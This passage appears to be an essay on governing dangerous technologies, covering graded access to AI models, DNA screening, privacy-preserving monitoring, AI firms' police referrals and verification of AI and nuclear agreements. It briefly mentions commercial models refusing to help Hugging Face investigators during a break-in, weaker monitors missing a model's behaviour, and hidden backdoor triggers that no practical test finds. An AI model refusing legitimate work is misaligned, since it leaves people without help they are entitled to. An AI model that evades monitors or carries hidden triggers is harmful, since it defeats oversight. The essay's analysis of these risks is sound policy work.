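The hard part is recognizing when an answer falls into a restricted category. A company could train separate models with and without the restricted knowledge, but it might need dozens. It could use a second program to check the answers, which is practical now, but a program weaker than the model may miss what the model is doing. Wybitul suggests confining each kind of dangerous knowledge to a separate module inside the model. An attacker who kept a module from switching on to avoid detection would then lose its knowledge too. Nobody had tested this when he proposed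 it.

He argues that graded access is a clear improvement wherever a model would otherwise refuse, because legitimate users who pass the check get answers and those who fail it are no worse off than before. The argument doesn't extend to questions that models now answer freely, since a check would take those answers away from everyone who cannot or will not register.

A credential does not prove good intentions either. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though an expert panel later found the scientific evidence less conclusive than the FBI had claimed. A scientist in that position would have passed almost any professional check. Credentials reduce the number of people who could attack, but they may do little about the most capable ones.

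Wybitul admits that linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. He recommends clear privacy policies and logging methods that protect individual users. The risk is probably greater than with DNA orders, because people ask AI models about their illnesses, debts, marriages and politics. Companies could reduce the risk by recording identities only for restricted categories of request, but governments might then press them to add categories unrelated to mass destruction.

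He says little about appeals. For researchers in countries without suitable certificates, he proposes manual approval until something better is available. A fair system would also need to give a reason for each refusal and let someone outside the original decision reverse it. Appeals would have to be quick, because a week-long appeal would have been useless to Hugging Face's investigators when commercial models refused to help them during the break-in of July 2026.

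AI companies already use a form of graded access. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. This arrangement saves money because the company trains only once, and it lets the company change a customer's permissions in minutes. But the model that most customers use still contains the dangerous capability, so the restriction depends on the safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the weights.

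In the United States, the companies largely make these decisions themselves. The Straits Times reports that the president, in a June 2026 order, asked developers to give the government voluntary access to their models but did not require them to get approval before releasing them.

### How long a restriction lasts

A restriction on a hosted model loses most of its effect once an equally capable open-weight model is available. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, but its estimate covered only cyber tasks.

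Those figures don't translate exactly into months of safety. A company that tests a model privately for three months before releasing it gives defenders three more months to prepare, if it warns them. An open model might match a closed one on general tests and still lag in virology, or the reverse. The largest open models also need expensive servers. Companies that rent these out can check their customers, but a criminal group with enough money could buy its own.

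Even so, the estimates suggest that graded access to a hosted model can delay the spread of a capability by months but cannot prevent it. A four-month delay is long enough to fix many software flaws but too short to develop a new vaccine. If an open model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, protection would depend mainly on safeguards at the later, physical steps.

This makes DNA screening more important as AI improves. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories consider it one of the most effective and least restrictive measures. The AI companies have an interest in this proposal because it puts the legal duty on another industry. But leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also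 signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page from FAI, one of the letter's organizers.

### Why not make companies pay for the damage?

Licensing requires permission before anybody has done harm, while liability lets companies act as they like and makes them pay for any harm afterwards. For most products, liability has advantages. The company usually understands its product better than any official, it can choose the cheapest way to make it safe, and nobody has to wait for a permit.

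The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why liability gives a company too little reason to prevent damage greater than its assets. If a company worth $10 billion sells a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. The company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would save the public an average of $500 million a year, but it would save the company only $5 million, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it.

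Compulsory insurance narrows this gap, because insurers charge careful customers less and can inspect the premises. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company both insured and inspected boilers, which exploded often enough for the company to learn what made them dangerous. In the example above, however, insurance would make the precaution worth buying only if the cover reached $100 billion. Insurers would also have no past claims to help them price the risk of a first engineered pandemic.

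Nuclear power shows the limits of liability and insurance. American operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a common pool after an accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident passed ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. Both countries also require operators to have a licence. A disaster that killed a billion people might also leave no working courts to hear claims.

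Liability can still help to enforce a licence. The new American DNA policy lets the government treat a breach of the rules as fraud under the False Claims Act, the law against cheating the government out of money. A laboratory can then face a penalty for buying from an uncertified supplier even if no disaster follows. The threat is credible because a laboratory can pay a penalty for a missed check, though it could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

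### Legitimate users and established companies

Checks can exclude people who pose little danger but lack the right credentials. An amateur biologist has no institution to vouch for them, a young company has no track record, and a researcher in a poor country may be unable to get a certificate that American or European suppliers recognize. Penalties can also make suppliers and universities too cautious. If one mistake could cost a university its federal money, its safety office has a strong incentive to refuse an unusual but legitimate project.

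Large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. If compliance costs $1 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales and 20 per cent of the revenue of one with $5 million. Gupta and Reddie make this complaint about AI controls based on computing power, which they say ration access by capital instead of demonstrated risk. Hopkins warns that DNA screening could also suffer regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Capture would be a particular risk with Bostrom's small number of providers, because each would be hard to replace and its experts would know more than the inspectors.

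Gammack says that voluntary screening also rewards the least responsible suppliers, because one that skips the checks may win orders that a careful one delays or refuses. He has an obvious commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone, but his argument could still be right.

Governments can reduce large suppliers' advantage by paying for the shared parts of the system. SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, both non-profits, already offer free screening tools, so a small supplier does not have to build its own. The American policy also tasks NIST with maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and testing the screening systems, but only "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts whether enough money will arrive in time. If it doesn't, small suppliers could wait longest for certification and lose their federally funded customers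 in the meantime.

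## Monitoring that reveals only violations

Suppliers who check their customers learn a good deal about people who have done nothing wrong. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, uses the example of a bomb-sniffing dog to show that a check can reveal much less. A guard who opens a suitcase to look for explosives sees everything in it, including letters and medicines. If a dog sniffs the suitcase instead and doesn't react, the guard learns only that it holds no explosives. According to the Foresight Institute, Garfinkel sees no reason why a system that detects dangers must reveal anything else.

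For a similar reason, the US Supreme Court has held that, under certain conditions, a dog sniff that can reveal only contraband does not count as a search. But dogs are less reliable than this argument requires. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues asked 18 handlers and their dogs to search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives, and told the handlers that paper markers in some of the rooms showed where a scent was hidden. The teams reported finds in most of the searches. Either the dogs picked up cues from their handlers or the handlers saw what they expected to see. A detector that reveals little can still be wrong, and its operator can influence the result.

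### Computing on hidden data

Cryptographers have developed several ways to get an answer from data without showing the data to whoever needs the answer.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their figures. Suppose three laboratories want to know how many dangerous samples they have lost in total, but none will admit its own number. The first has lost four. It splits 4 into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 52, −31 and −17, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other two do the same with their numbers. Each laboratory then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the true total, and no laboratory has seen another's number. However, if two laboratories work together, they can find the third's number by subtracting their own losses from the total.

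Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it. A hospital could therefore have a cloud company analyse its scans without the company seeing them. In monitoring, the police would never see the alarm if the suspect held the key, but if the police held it, they could decrypt the data as well as the alarm. Designers can deal with this by splitting the key among several holders who must cooperate to use it.

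A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a doorman needs to know only that a customer is over 18, but her driver's licence also shows him her name and address. A digital licence could use a zero-knowledge proof to confirm only that she is over 18.

Differential privacy hides individuals from people who read published statistics. It adds random noise to a result, so that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of publishing any given answer by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 10.5 per cent. Health officials can use it to follow an epidemic, but it cannot find a single plotter, because it keeps any one person from having much effect on the answer.

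People already use some of these tools. In 2008, Danish farmers traded sugar beet contracts through an auction that used multiparty computation to keep their bids secret, and the US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to its 2020 results. The Foresight Institute says that encrypted face recognition also exists, which is true at least of prototypes. In 2010, Margarita Osadchy and colleagues described a prototype that compared camera images with a secret list of suspects and disclosed only matches. Searching the activities of a whole population this way would be a far larger task.

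### Five parts, applied to a DNA order

Drexler suggested the name "structured transparency" for the general aim. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) defines it as enforcing agreed standards about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. The online essay *Security without Dystopia* presents the idea as a way to avoid the supposed choice between invasive surveillance and insecurity.

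Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty to three problems. The owner of information loses control of it once somebody else has a copy. A useful fact usually comes bundled with others, as on the driver's licence. And an overseer brought in to prevent misuse of the information could misuse it too. They divide the solution into five parts, which apply well to an order for synthetic DNA. The company placing the order might be working on an unannounced vaccine and not want its rivals to know. The screening service also has to keep its list of dangerous sequences secret, because the list could help an attacker.

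Input privacy means the service can process the order without reading it. SecureDNA, one of the free screening tools, already does something like this. It scrambles short fragments of the order with the help of several servers, each holding part of a key, and looks for matches among the scrambled fragments. A supplier that makes the DNA still has to know what to make, but if the company has its own benchtop machine, nobody outside the company needs to know.

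Output privacy means that nobody can work out the hidden information from the answer. The service should learn only whether there was a match. Each refusal also gives the customer a clue to what is on the list, so the service has to limit how often anyone can ask.

Input verification confirms that the service checked the real order. Without it, a customer could submit a harmless sequence and make a different one. The American rule that benchtop machines must refuse unauthorized jobs would largely prevent this if each approval covered only one exact sequence.

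Output verification shows that the check ran properly and against the whole list. An auditor can test this by submitting known dangerous sequences, or the software can supply a cryptographic proof.

Flow governance determines who can change the rules or open a flagged order. Suppose any three of five keyholders can open one, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to abuse that power. The chance that at least three would do so is about 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five cuts that chance to one in 100,000. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of being absent or obstructive when a real threat appears, the five-key system fails to open the order 41 per cent of the time, while the three-key system fails about 0.9 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the keyholders act independently, so five officials of the same government would not provide the same protection.

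Most laboratories would disclose nothing under this scheme. When lawful research on dangerous pathogens produced a match, reviewers would have to ask questions, so a few of them would learn about the work, rather than everyone who handles the order.

### Two systems that never went into use

ThinThread was an attempt to build such limits into state surveillance. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), developed it with colleagues in the late 1990s. According to the Foresight Institute, the prototype would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to connect the target with serious crime. The institute says the NSA cancelled ThinThread and eventually adopted a system without these protections.

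Other accounts support that outline but differ on the reason. The Baltimore Sun reported in 2006 that ThinThread had done well in tests but lost out to Trailblazer, a much bigger programme favoured by the agency's director, Michael Hayden. According to the newspaper, after the attacks of September 2001 the agency kept ThinThread's tools for analysing data but left out the encryption and a feature that monitored analysts for abuse. Hayden later wrote that his technical experts had found parts of the system elegant but did not think it would scale. Binney and Hayden both had reputations at stake, and much of the record is still secret, so it is hard to say who was right about the engineering. If the Sun's account is correct, though, the agency could easily remove the privacy protections, and did so when it was in a hurry.

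Apple got further with the cryptography. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to its online storage against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would learn nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches, and it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Only images listed by child-protection organizations in at least two countries would count. Critics replied that a government could force Apple to search for other pictures, such as banned political posters. Researchers soon produced harmless images that the matching software confused with each other. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 without launching it. The encryption had not failed, but many people did not believe that the list would stay limited to images of child sexual abuse.

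### How AI companies watch conversations

AI companies' current monitoring is cruder. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems analyse what ChatGPT users write and how they behave. When the software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. OpenAI's earlier statement *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

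In June 2025 this system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in British Columbia who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees looked at the messages, and some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, according to *The chatbot killer* in the Financial Express, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but decided the case did not meet its standard for a referral. On 10 February 2026 eight people died in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, and the police named Van Rootselaar as the suspect. OpenAI has since said it would refer the same account today.

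According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also draws on the Journal, OpenAI used to make about 15 to 30 referrals to law enforcement a year. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate some 27 to 53 times as high. That is about one referral for every four million users, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in October 2025. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how many conversations it had searched. The number of innocent conversations its staff read is also unknown. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

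Anthropic does much the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes three conversations with its chatbot Claude that reached the police between August and early October 2026. Prosecutors charged a Florida woman over a threat to shoot up a sheriff's office, and police in San Antonio arrested a man who had asked about shooting at a school. A user in San Francisco who threatened Anthropic's chief executive was not charged. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 omits referrals the company makes on its own initiative, so the public does not know how many there are.

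Some of these referrals may well have saved lives, but others have harmed people who may have posed no danger. On 2 December, South Korean police searched the home of a man who had told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. They found no explosives, and he said he was joking, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days over conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his son. He denies it, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over the man's questions without ChatGPT's replies, as Rijo reports. Disclosing only part of a conversation generally protects privacy, but in this case it may have removed context he needed for his defence.

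Unlike the dog, these systems read every conversation in plain form, and the companies can look at it again later. Each company writes its own rule and changes it when it likes, and no judge approves a referral beforehand. In at least two of the Anthropic cases, the company or its chief executive was the target of the threat. The company had good reason to call the police, but it is not an impartial judge of whether such a threat is credible.

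Governments are adding duties of their own. A Canadian bill introduced in June 2026 would require chatbots to have crisis protocols for violence and self-harm, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more* (2026). A second Canadian bill would do the opposite of Garfinkel's dog by making electronic service providers retain more metadata (records such as who contacted whom, and when) about their customers. It would also let officials demand information without a warrant in some cases. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reports that the government says Canada is the only G7 country without such a law. More than 20 civil society groups have asked the prime minister to intervene.

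None of the cases described here involved a weapon of mass destruction. The same staff could notice someone who asks for help with a pathogen, and a project that takes months would give them many chances. But a careful attacker who has read about these arrests can use an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company sees the conversation.

### Active shields

ThinThread existed as a prototype, and the AI companies' systems are in daily use, but active shields are only a proposal. The idea goes back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and the Foresight Institute has worked it into a plan for a world without a single ruler.

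Sensors in laboratories, factories and perhaps homes would collect encrypted data about dangerous technologies. Software would check the data against criteria the participants had agreed in advance, and would reveal information to humans only when those criteria were met. If it detected an attack, machines would intervene physically. The institute calls this shield multipolar because each power would run its own part, and the parts would watch each other. If one part used force illegitimately, the rest would combine to shut it down. This "mutually suspicious" system would not depend on any member being honest.

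This works only if the other members are strong enough. Nine of ten equal powers can restrain the tenth, but the others cannot restrain a member that has more than half of the total force. The institute accepts that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power.

Members would also struggle to detect a monitor that secretly reads private data or passes it to a friendly government, because this leaves nothing visible, unlike the use of force. The institute hopes that each part could prove in zero knowledge that it had released only what the rules allowed. Such a proof covers what the approved program did but not a hidden second copy of the data, so someone would still have to make sure that the sensors sent their readings only to that program.

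The institute proposes that machines that use force carry the equivalent of a police officer's body camera. A drone able to kill would record what led up to each death, and the recording would become public after a delay. The institute would accept a twenty-year delay at first and try to negotiate a shorter one later. Families of those killed would wait a long time for an explanation, but an officer who expects the footage to come out eventually has some reason to behave.

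The closest existing model the institute offers for mutual checking is a blockchain such as Ethereum, where thousands of computers verify a shared record. The other computers can ignore one that breaks the rules, but ignoring an armed drone wouldn't stop it.

The weapon determines how much of life a shield would have to observe. Hardly anybody has a private reason to trade in uranium, so nuclear monitoring barely affects ordinary people. Someone could do dangerous work with molecules on a bench, with the same equipment used for harmless work, and the institute fears that homes might not remain private. Encryption would limit what the watchers learned, but people would still live among sensors.

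### Letting everyone watch everyone

In *The Transparent Society*, David Brin proposed opening surveillance information to everybody instead of locking it up. He expected cameras to spread regardless of the law, so he thought privacy laws would mostly stop ordinary citizens from seeing what the cameras recorded. With equal access, citizens could catch abuses by the police, ministers and company directors, including spying on people's intimate lives. Brin expected some privacy to survive because a peeping neighbour would also be on camera.

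The security expert Bruce Schneier called this a myth in 2008, because it ignores how unequal people's power is. When a police officer demands someone's identity card, the officer can use the information on it to search, detain or charge them. Seeing the officer's card in return gives that person very little power. Equal access to information can leave the weaker side worse off, since the stronger side can do more with it.

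Brin rejected the criticism, saying his argument never depended on a lone citizen being the officer's equal, because citizens can act together through newspapers, courts and campaigning organizations. He thinks these have restrained the powerful far better than hiding from them has. Bystanders' films of police violence support him up to a point, because they have helped to convict officers who had reported the events differently. But such films achieve little where the courts are not independent, which supports Schneier.

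The Foresight Institute adds that even if all the footage were public, analysing it would cost money, so large organizations would learn much more from it than individuals. People with embarrassing secrets would also be open to extortion. A laboratory camera that lets the public check for dangerous work also shows them how it is done, which is dangerous if a weapon of mass destruction is easy to make once someone knows the method. Brin's remedy is therefore much better suited to watching the people who run a monitoring system than to watching for such weapons.

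### Rules, sensors and false alarms

Encrypting a monitoring system does not limit what it can be set to look for. Trask and colleagues ask for whom an information flow is supposed to be ideal, and note that somebody could use perfectly private methods to manipulate people. A trainer needs months to teach a detection dog a new scent, but an engineer can add a banned slogan to a system's list of triggers in seconds, and nobody under surveillance would notice. The safest triggers are narrow and physical, such as a particular DNA sequence, because a trigger like "intent to cause harm" is much easier to interpret broadly.

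Publishing the rule would let attackers plan around it, but keeping it secret would leave citizens unable to tell whether it has changed. A partial answer is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the rule, a short code that would change if anyone altered the rule, and to have the system prove that every alarm came from the rule with that fingerprint. The public would then know that nobody had swapped the rule, but not whether it was fair, so inspectors from organizations that distrust each other would have to read it for them. Trask and colleagues suggest something similar for credit scores, where outside auditors could test a secret formula for bias without making it public.

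This is harder when the rule is a trained AI model, because inspectors may have no readable rule to check. They can test the model on thousands of examples and still miss a hidden trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no practical test would find.

Sensors create what blockchain developers call the oracle problem. A proof can show that software processed its data correctly, but not that the data was true. An attacker might cover the camera, swap the sample or feed the system a recording of an empty room. Several sensors of different kinds, owned by rival parties, would be harder to fool, but they would cost more and put more outsiders' equipment in the laboratory.

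False alarms undermine the main promise of these systems, which is to reveal only violations. At the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate used earlier for Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, a worldwide system would expose the private data of about 8.2 million innocent people. The rate would have to fall to one in a million for half of the people exposed to be real attackers.

A second automatic test, applied before anybody sees the data, would cut the number of innocent people wrongly flagged from 8.2 million to 8,200 if it had the same 0.1 per cent error rate and its errors were independent of the first test's. In practice, the two tests might make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging someone who is writing a thriller about a bomb plot. Better software also helps. In early testing, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child abuse flagged 48 per cent fewer pictures while finding the same number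 of real cases, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), which means the share of flagged images that were real cases nearly doubled.

Errors would do the most harm in an active shield, which could kill an innocent person if it sent an armed machine without human approval. The case for requiring that approval is therefore strongest where the shield's designers most want it to act quickly.

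### The danger of going first

Even a well-designed shield could provoke the war it was meant to prevent. A power that can build a shield that respects everyone's privacy and independence can also build one that doesn't, and rivals may be unable to tell which it is until it is running. Sensors dense enough to find a weapon in a garage might also find mobile missile launchers, which would allow the first power to complete a shield to attack without fearing retaliation. A rival that feared this would have a reason to attack before the shield was complete, even if the builder had no such plan. The Foresight Institute admits to a "great fear" that an active shield would amount to a permanent military takeover.

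It recommends open designs, mutual defence pacts and deployment by all parties at the same time. Building the system in small stages would probably be safer than switching it all on at once. The first stage would be sensors in civilian laboratories, and the armed machines would come last, if they are built at all. No stage would then give one side a decisive lead. But each power would need a way to check that the others had not secretly gone further.

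## How rival powers could verify each other's restraint

A power will rarely accept a limit unless it can detect when its rivals break that limit. Verification means checking compliance by agreed technical or institutional means. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether agreements on AI are politically feasible can depend on verification.

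Rival powers can verify an agreed limit only if it applies to something inspectors can measure, such as the number of warheads rather than aggressive intentions, and if a breach leaves traces that outsiders can find. Inspectors should learn as little as possible about everything else, because they could use a visit to a weapons plant to spy. In 1999 American officials told reporters that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping, which gave other governments good reason to be wary of inspectors.

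Inspections must also give warning early enough for the other powers to respond. Suppose a state needs twelve months to turn a secret breach into a usable weapon. If inspectors take three months to detect the breach and the other powers take six more to respond, the response comes three months before the weapon is ready. If better technology cuts the state's work to eight months, the same response comes one month too late.

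### The plan of 1946

The United States faced these problems as soon as it had the atomic bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which it published in March 1946 with advice from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. Because civilian and military nuclear plants do much of the same work, inspectors would have to guess how each government meant to use its plants.

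The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the dangerous steps, including uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production. Countries could still run small research reactors under licence. A country caught with its own enrichment plant would be in breach, whatever the plant's stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs and some time to react.

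The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while its rival still had the only bombs, while the Soviet proposal required the United States to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted. A better sequence might not have saved it, since Stalin's bomb programme was already well under way.

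### Counting plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

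The agency's basic method resembles stocktaking in a shop. For each plant and period, it calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the plutonium needs little further work. This is feasible at a small plant but hard at a very large one. At full capacity, Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho would separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras, and compares buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms and pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the same at data centres.

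Stocktaking covers only what a state declares. In the 1980s Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret enrichment programme partly at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs for dust particles that can reveal enrichment. Even so, an Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 before the agency knew about it. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

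In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The other powers had fourteen years' warning but failed to stop it from testing a bomb in 2006, three years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors can also lose track of material they have already found. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer confirm where Iran kept about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

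Despite these failures, few states have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, and there are now nine. American alliances and the cost of a bomb partly explain this. But inspections also gave governments a way to reassure their neighbours, and forced cheats to build separate secret plants, which are expensive and may be discovered.

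### Finding the chips

Proposals for verifying limits on AI mostly treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. The chips are hard to make and few companies are involved, so nobody could build a secret factory for them today. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the fast memory the chips need.

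*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would let governments halt the largest AI training runs. It starts with a register of powerful chips. Each chip would get a cryptographic identity at the factory, and its owners would report every transfer, its location and its intended use. Customs officers would check shipments against the register, and auditors would compare it with factory output and make surprise visits to data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that inspectors could read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs.

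A chip could also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless somebody extracts the key. Nvidia built optional location software in 2025. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that secure versions are at least two years away and say that until then tracking chips would require physical inspections, which are politically difficult.

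New chips are easier to track than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. A separate public search, which looked only for large data centres, located those housing about 15 per cent of the total. Sites that use more than about ten megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, can be reliably identified in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment, while smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

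The $160 million smuggling network that Gomes cites could have supplied about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips as large-scale computing, so an agreement ought to cover a project of that size. But it would be only about half the size that satellites reliably detect. Not every missing chip would matter, though. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a treaty whose inspectors look for large numbers of chips in undeclared places, much as the IAEA looks for a bomb's worth of plutonium.

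### Checking what the chips do

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. Baker and colleagues would have companies confidentially declare their large AI projects. Inspectors would then check that each declaration is true, that the declared work obeys the rules, that known chips are not doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will try to get past the weakest check, so if three of them catch 95 per cent of violations and the fourth catches 30 per cent, the whole system catches about 30 per cent.

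The paper therefore proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all four checks. One layer uses the AI chips themselves, which could sign a certificate recording the code and data behind each result. Leading chips already have suitable security features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot for confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features. If a flaw were in the hardware, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

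Two layers of verification use separate devices that both sides have examined. Network taps would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. Trusted computers could rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run and check whether the results match. Chips that drew much more power than the declared work needed would probably be doing something else as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, but it does not cover undeclared chips.

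The remaining layers are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. They need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. A government could reduce that chance to 2 per cent by using only 20 people and vetting them until each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking.

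Fear can keep even large groups silent. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them, and Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Baker and colleagues would give inspectors regular private contact with staff to make it harder for governments to silence those staff. They also expect this check to weaken if AI takes over much of the work, because fewer people would know about a violation.

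Other methods would limit the chips directly. Under offline licensing, a chip can do only a fixed number of calculations before its owner must get a new licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider limiting how many chips can work together, and encrypting finished models so that nobody can release them without approval. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature.

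| Method | Present state | Expected time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | In use in other fields | Available at short notice | Baker and colleagues |
| Licences added by software update | Feasible on existing chips, but easy to tamper with | Up to a year of research | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Limits on linking chips | Partly feasible with existing equipment | Under a year of research | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
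| Locks on finished models | Needs changes to the chips | One to five years of research | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Secure meters inside chips | No working prototype | 18 months to four years, then four more to spread | Ansari |
| Network taps and power sensors | Technical problems unsolved | No date given | Baker and colleagues |

The quick methods are also the easiest to get around. For example, Google DeepMind has shown that developers can train a model across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them, which makes limits on linking chips less useful. Ansari argues that hardware would be good enough if breaking it left evidence, as with the IAEA's seals, so governments should not wait for hardware that nobody can break.

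### Buterin's weekly signatures

If legal liability proved too weak, Vitalik Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. This would slow every power at once and give people time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a small trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. Any one of these bodies could start a pause by refusing to sign.

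The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. Laws tend to exempt the armed forces, but Buterin thinks such exemptions would be much harder to build into this system. He leaves out consumer computers, and expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the system to them. He prefers this to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would race ahead and then force China to accept limits.

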